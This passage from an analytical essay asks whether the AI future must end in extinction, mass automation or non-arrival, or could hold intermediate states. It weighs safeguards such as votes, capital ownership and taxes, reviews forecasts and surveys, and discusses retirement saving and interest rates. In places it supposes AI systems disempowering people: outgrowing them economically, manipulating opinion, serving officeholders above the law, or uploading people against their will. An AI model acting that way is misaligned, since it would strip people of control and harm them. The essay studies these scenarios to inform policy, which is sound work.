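To reach half within 10 to 80 years, they would need an advantage of about 17% to 140% a year throughout that time. This is conceivable for software that can copy itself in minutes. But selection is powerful only if it continues uninterrupted, and whoever controls the chips and power that copies need can stop the faster growth. The essay itself mentions that the Hutterites and some other religious groups have many more children than their neighbours but have not come to dominate the surrounding culture.

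The author accepts that superintelligent AI systems might agree to prevent such a race, if they did so before the fastest expanders became too strong. The agreement would need a permanent safeguard, powerful enough to stop any dangerous expansion and wise enough to permit harmless change. Every good future the author knows of would need something close to godlike power to enforce it.

A commenter who favours muddling through replied that they could not see a good future *with* such a power either. Someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 might have foreseen trains, but not nuclear weapons or the internet, and any detailed plan for a permanently good industrial future would have failed or done harm. Central control over AI would probably go to people who already hold power, some of them cruel, and it might never be possible to take it away from them. The commenter recommends dealing with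 the problems already in sight because there seems to be no alternative, but does not predict that this will work.

In reply, the author agreed that it would be false to say flatly that nobody can safely muddle through, because people might muddle their way to the safeguards they need. The two both expect danger but disagree about whether anyone can usefully plan so far ahead.

Another commenter noted that if a region of space were impossible to conquer, or not worth the trouble, the people in it would survive but lose the rest of the universe. The essay's ending is also broader than extinction, because it includes AI uploading people to computers against their will and people changing themselves beyond recognition to keep up. Some of these endings would be neither extinction nor mass automation.

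### What could hold an intermediate state in place

A law, custom or other protection can sustain an intermediate state only if it still works as AI improves. Human skill at difficult tasks protects people only until machines acquire the same skill. Votes, ownership of capital, taxes on AI income and enforceable limits might protect them for longer.

A law passed by a majority of unemployed citizens would be as valid as any other, but someone would still have to carry it out. The loyalty of the AI used by the police, the army and the tax office would therefore be especially important. Elections could remain meaningful after mass unemployment if those systems obeyed the law, but if they obeyed whoever held office, a government could lose an election and stay in power. Kulveit and colleagues add that more direct democracy would not be enough, because it would leave the state more exposed to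 AI that manipulates public opinion.

How much capital people keep depends largely on who else can own it. Suppose people own 90% of all capital, and AI systems or companies that no person really controls own the other 10%. Everyone earns the same return, but people spend 3% of their wealth each year on living, while the other owners reinvest everything. People's share falls to 66% after 50 years and 30% after a century. They may still be far richer than at the start, so their disempowerment is relative, and it requires no theft. If the law prevents AI from owning anything, and courts can disregard companies that exist only on paper, people's share stays at 100%.

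Taxes could correct both this drift and the unequal distribution of capital among people, but payments would depend on the goodwill of whoever collects the money. Norway is an encouraging precedent because it has remained a stable democracy despite a large oil income. However, it was already a democracy before it found the oil, and its workers still pay a lot of tax. This suggests setting up a fund or a guaranteed income while governments still need their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues include taxes and limits on AI among their proposals but expect such measures to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it.

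Enforceable limits would protect the other three. A rule that keeps AI from owning property or commanding police is useless if nobody can detect a breach. Limits can also become easier to keep over time. Jedlička describes how early choices become locked in through sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate. A hospital system designed around human nurses, with colleges that train them and a union that represents them, would be expensive to replace even if machines became better at the work.

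Whether these supports are enough depends on how many the intermediate state needs and whether they fail independently. Suppose each of the four has a 20% chance of failing within 50 years. If the failures are independent, the state has a 99.8% chance of lasting that long when any one support is enough, and a 41% chance when it needs all four. If the supports always fail together, the chance is 80% however many it needs. People who trust in checks and balances have something like the first calculation in mind. Kulveit and colleagues expect each failure to make the next more likely, so having several supports adds much less safety than it seems to.

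### Not forever, and not long enough to matter

Bostrom's argument concerns tens of thousands of years, while the smooth-takeoff essay concerns decades. The timescale matters because an intermediate state with a 2% chance of ending each year will almost certainly end within a thousand years, but has a 40% chance of lasting longer than a 45-year working life.

Premise 6 requires a much higher risk if "soon" means within a lifetime. For an intermediate state to have less than a 10% chance of lasting 50 years, *h* must exceed about 4.5% a year, and for 20 years it must exceed about 11%. None of the three arguments for instability establishes a risk this high. Grace gives no rate, Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable, and the smooth-takeoff essay presents its estimate of decades as a guess.

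The required risk is higher still because one intermediate state can replace another. Suppose the present state has a 2% chance of ending each year, and half of all endings lead to another intermediate state. The yearly risk of leaving the intermediate states altogether is then only 1%. The chance of still being in one after 50 years is 61%, compared with 36% if every ending led out of them.

The best reply in defense of premise 6 is that AI could speed up change. Past institutions lasted for decades in a world that changed at a human pace. If AI packs a century of invention into ten years, an arrangement might face a century's worth of shocks in that time. A 2% yearly risk of ending would then become about 18% a year, leaving less than a 2% chance of lasting 20 years. Such acceleration is plausible if AI research runs mostly without people, but much less so if adoption is slow or governments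 control the pace, as many intermediate scenarios assume.

Even a short intermediate period could affect what follows. Jedlička cites Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute among railway companies over the width of their tracks. The companies are gone, but most British trains still run on tracks of the width Parliament chose. Decisions made during thirty years of partial automation could similarly settle whether AI may own property and whether the public has a share in the companies that run it. Those decisions would make a large difference to most people's lives if mass automation followed.

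## Probability estimates and the decisions that depend on them

How much anyone should prepare for an intermediate period depends partly on how likely one is. Researchers hardly ever ask forecasters for that likelihood directly. They ask when AI will reach a given level of ability, or how good or bad its effects will be, and readers must infer the likelihood of intermediate scenarios from the answers.

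### Forecasts of the five worlds

The closest thing to a direct estimate is the Metaculus question about which of Aaronson and Barak's five worlds will exist in 2050. In mid-2025, when 230 people had made a forecast, Metaculus showed these combined probabilities:

| World | Probability | Place in the three-outcome claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | non-arrival |
| Futurama | 27.1% | none |
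| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | none, or mass automation if job losses are nearly total |
| Singularia | 20% | mass automation, if machines do nearly all the work |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | extinction |

Later in 2025, 245 forecasters on Metaculus put Futurama at 29.9%, AI-Dystopia at 26.3% and Singularia at 18.3%. Another set of Metaculus figures, with the same number of forecasters, had AI-Dystopia at 24.4%, so a change of two points means little.

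The forecasters gave almost 30% to Futurama, an intermediate scenario. Adding AI-Dystopia brings the intermediate total to about 56%, though some of those worlds would count as mass automation. The forecasters therefore gave a large share of their probability, perhaps most of it, to futures that cannot happen if the three-outcome claim is true.

These forecasters are volunteers who made their forecasts before the AI advances of 2026. They will not receive scores until 2050, and would receive none after Paperclipalypse, the extinction scenario, so a forecaster who cared only about points would give it zero probability.

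### Surveys of AI researchers

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. For one question, respondents assumed that machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). About two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of this group gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least 5% to an extremely good one.

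This scale measures how good an outcome is, so the middle of the scale is not the same as an intermediate scenario. People could lose all paid work and end up slightly better off, or keep their jobs under a government of machines and be miserable.

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 responses. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The question combines extinction and disempowerment, which premise 5 has to keep separate. Someone who answered 20% might have meant 19% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse.

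Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, but the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime.

The wording of the question can matter even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of large framing effects in these surveys. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date was 2116 when Grace and colleagues asked about machines being able to do every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close. The 69-year gap is more likely a sign that the answers are unreliable than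 a forecast of a long intermediate period, because both questions were about what machines could do, not what people would use them for.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. In April and May 2026 it asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI would be comparable to a technology of the century, such as electricity. They gave a 24% chance that it would be comparable to a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be as important as the rise of humans. They gave the remaining 30% to smaller effects.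 Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers.

Electricity falls short of Karnofsky's threshold for transformative AI, so these experts in effect gave transformative AI about a 35% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 65% chance of arriving later or never.

The panel also forecast AGI, which the institute defined as commercially available AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as the people it could replace. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039. AGI in this sense could arrive while most people still had jobs, because the definition excludes physical work and includes AI that is too expensive to replace workers.

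These answers suggest roughly a 10% to 35% chance of an intermediate scenario in 2040. The chance of AGI by 2039 is about 20% (0.8 × 0.25). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, even if AI progressed rapidly. If every world with AGI already had mass automation and every such catastrophe were an extinction, those outcomes would account for 25 of the 35 percentage points, leaving about 10% for intermediate scenarios. If people were slow to adopt AGI and catastrophes were rare, the figure would be closer to 35%. The range is only a rough indication because the calculation mixes means with medians and uses answers from two surveys.

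Experts expect surprisingly moderate economic growth even from very capable AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts for a scenario in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing at 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. An economy growing at 5% doubles about every 14 years, which is far faster than the modest line on the Dallas Fed chart but far slower than the near-vertical one. The growth forecast doesn't show how many people would have jobs, but it suggests most experts expect obstacles to remain after machines can do nearly everything.

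The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A single restriction would be weak evidence against premise 4, because that premise concerns lasting limits. Experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The three-outcome claim does not distinguish that future from one in which all eight remain democracies.

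The panel's answers are easy to misreport. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute first described one result as the probability of rapid progress, when the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. A panellist who is certain that 40% will choose "rapid" should answer 40%, even though they see no chance that a majority will choose it. The institute later corrected its wording.

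### What the American public expects

For their paper on economic scenarios, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults between 11 and 23 August 2026 through the polling company Morning Consult. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how much of AI's capability people would put to use, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

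The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. Respondents also expected AI to cut the time for a suitable task by about a third and to work alone about half the time, and they expected displaced workers to need about eight months to find a new occupation. When the researchers ran each person's answers through their model, the median result for 2030 was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, almost identical to their substantial scenario.

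The match is less impressive than it looks because respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment, and the researchers took all the model's other settings from the substantial scenario, which pulls the results towards that scenario. Only 3,259 people, about 30% of the sample, answered all five items. The questions did not cover extinction or loss of control. An economy 8.6% larger in 2030 would still count as one in which transformative AI has not yet arrived.

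Adults were also deeply split, which the median doesn't show. About 39% thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and 40% thought it never would. About 30% expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nearly all of forecasters' large recent mistakes about AI's abilities have been underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September.

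Forecasts were furthest off on famous open problems. Todd reports that when the research group AI Impacts, which had also run the 2023 survey, questioned more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, their median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published its computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance of such a result by 2040 at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%.

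Some forecasts were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But the same forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared 169 people's 2022 forecasts on 38 questions with the results. It found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well, which gives little reason to trust one group and ignore the other.

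Forecasts about the economy have been more accurate than forecasts about what AI could do. Most forecasters, including Todd, did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. The mistakes about AI's abilities are a good reason to lower the probability of no transformative AI, but they don't show how to divide the difference among extinction, mass automation and intermediate scenarios.

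### One peak or two

Someone who expects either catastrophe or utopia has a bimodal view of the future. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* attributes a simplified version of this view to the LessWrong community. In that version, a very powerful AI arrives, and either everyone dies or life becomes close to perfect. The probability of doom and the date the AI arrives then summarise the whole forecast.

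The essay assigns much more probability to futures of middling value, for four reasons. AI may improve gradually, so that weaker systems change the world and make it more resilient before a dangerous one appears. Its abilities may remain uneven, for example superhuman at mathematics but ordinary at other things. Alignment may be fairly easy, but people may not use it to pursue very ambitious moral goals. Trading with AI may be easier than many people suppose.

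The essay lists these reasons with little argument. Uneven ability has the most support so far, since AI has solved famous mathematical problems without replacing most workers. The hope of trade is weaker, since it depends on AI needing what people produce.

Two forecasts with the same average can lead to different decisions. Suppose one person gives equal chances to a future worth 0 and a future worth 100, while another is certain of a future worth 50. The first should mainly try to make the good future more likely, while the second has more reason to improve ordinary institutions. The essay therefore recommends AI advisers that don't flatter their users and better treatment of AI systems that might have moral status.

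### Saving for retirement

Some decisions do not depend on the three-outcome claim. If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, reducing that risk is worthwhile whatever makes up the other 95%. Decisions about retirement saving do depend on the claim, because the value of money in old age varies so much between futures.

A simple rule for people who expect transformative AI is to multiply the amount they would normally save by the probability that it will not arrive before they retire. Someone who would normally save $10,000 a year, and sees a 40% chance that it will not arrive by then, would save $4,000. The reasoning is that savings will not matter if AI has killed everyone or made everyone rich.

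Now suppose that half of the remaining 60% belongs to a fourth outcome, in which wages fall but savings still buy things. The probabilities are then 40% for non-arrival, 30% for the fourth outcome and 30% for extinction or abundance. If *k* is the amount of saving a person needs in the fourth outcome, relative to a future without transformative AI, the rule becomes

yearly saving = $10,000 × (0.4 + 0.3*k*)

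| Saving needed in the fourth outcome | Yearly saving |
|---|---|
| none, as in the original rule | $4,000 |
| half the normal amount | $5,500 |
| the normal amount | $7,000 |
| twice the normal amount | $10,000 |

With *k* at 2, this person should save exactly as much as someone who had never heard of AI.

*k* could well be above 1, because savings might have to replace wages long before retirement. A worker on $60,000 who saves $7,000 a year for 15 years puts aside $105,000. If the wage then halves for the last 15 years of the career, the worker loses $450,000 in pay and still has retirement to fund.

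Higher returns could push *k* down. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the net return to capital in 2030 is 8.3% a year, compared with 6.5% without AI. If those rates lasted for twenty years, $10,000 would grow to about $49,000 instead of $35,000. Office workers also have more reason to save than electricians in this scenario, because their wages fall while electricians' wages rise.

The rule also recommends saving slightly too little, even under its own assumptions. Suppose someone works for 40 years and is retired for 20, with no interest or pension, and their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending. If *p* is the chance that savings will matter, the best fraction of income to save is 20*p*/(40 + 20*p*). This is a third when *p* is 1 and a sixth when *p* is 0.4, so a 40% chance justifies saving half the normal amount, while the rule recommends 40% of it. A 70% chance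 justifies saving 78% of the normal amount.

Even if the three-outcome claim were true, mass automation would not guarantee that everyone is rich. Someone with no shares, in a country with no basic income, would need savings more than they do now. The rule therefore depends on both the three-outcome claim and the assumption that the owners of the machines share the proceeds.

### Whether capital would matter more after AGI

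Some people argue the opposite, that money would matter more after AGI than it does now. A rich person who wants to build a successful company today has to find talented people and persuade them to join. After AGI, the same person could pay for more AI workers instead. Because nobody would need their talent, people without capital could no longer work their way up, and present inequalities might become permanent.

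The usual reply is that saving for one's own use is still not a good strategy. Everyone might die, or governments might replace markets with planning. If people kept control and became enormously rich, a little more wealth would make almost no difference to them, and even doubling their wealth might not make them much better off.

This reply is weaker if some futures leave people poor. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending, an extra $1,000 a year is worth about 100 times as much to someone living on $20,000 as to someone living on $2 million. Even if the poorer future has a 5% chance and the richer one 95%, the extra $1,000 adds about five times as much to expected satisfaction through the poorer future as through the richer one. Ignoring the probabilities, savings would have to grow about 100 times as much in the richer future to be worth the same in both.

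The case for owning capital is therefore strongest in an intermediate scenario with low wages, or under mass automation with unequal ownership. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, income from capital in 2030 is 81% higher than without AI, while total income from labour is almost unchanged.

Some kinds of capital would do better than others. Shares in an AI company could soar, but they could become worthless if a rival won or the government took over the company. Cash could lose value in the upheaval, and land would be useful to its owner only while courts enforced the title. Someone who expects AI to take their job has a good reason to own shares in companies that might benefit, but not to put all their money into one of them.

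### Interest rates as evidence

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish use real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) as evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die soon, so lenders would demand higher rates in either case. If long-term real rates are low, investors probably don't expect either outcome soon.

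Partial automation could have the opposite effect. Suppose that a saver expects spending to grow by 2% a year, discounts the future by 1% a year and again has logarithmic satisfaction. The most this saver would pay today for a safe dollar in ten years is

*P* = 0.99¹⁰ × average of (spending now ÷ spending in ten years)

and the corresponding yearly interest rate is *P*^(−1/10) − 1. A future in which the saver is dead adds nothing to the average. In the last three rows of the table, the saver still gives a 70% chance to normal growth.

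| What the saver expects in ten years | Lowest rate at which the saver would lend |
|---|---|
| normal growth | 3.0% |
| 30% chance that everyone is dead | 6.8% |
| 30% chance of spending five times as much as today | 5.7% |
| 30% chance of spending 40% less than today | 0.3% |

Someone who fears a large pay cut wants to save more, even at almost no interest. If partial automation threatened many people's wages, their extra saving would push interest rates down.

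Companies would push interest rates up by borrowing to build data centres, and owners of capital would push them up by saving less, because they would expect to be richer. These groups might well affect rates more than people who live mainly on wages, because those people own a small share of all bonds. In the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the net return to capital rises only from 6.5% to 7.0%. In their extreme scenario, it ends between 6.5% and 10.3%, depending on how readily investors supply capital. If the supply of capital were unlimited, GDP would be 43% higher and the return would not change. The return to capital differs from the interest rate on a safe bond. The researchers also note that their model leaves out the link between growth and returns, which could raise the return substantially.

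Low rates are therefore much weaker evidence against partial automation than against imminent extinction or shared abundance. Suppose an investor starts with the same probabilities as the saver above: 40% for no transformative AI, 30% for partial automation with falling wages and 30% for extinction or abundance. In this invented example, the investor thinks the chance of seeing low rates is 80% if transformative AI is not coming, 60% if partial automation is coming and 10% if extinction or abundance is coming. After seeing low rates, the investor should put 60% on no transformative AI, 34% on partial automation and 6% on extinction or abundance. An investor who had ruled out partial automation, and given its 30% to extinction or abundance, would instead become 84% confident that transformative AI was not coming.
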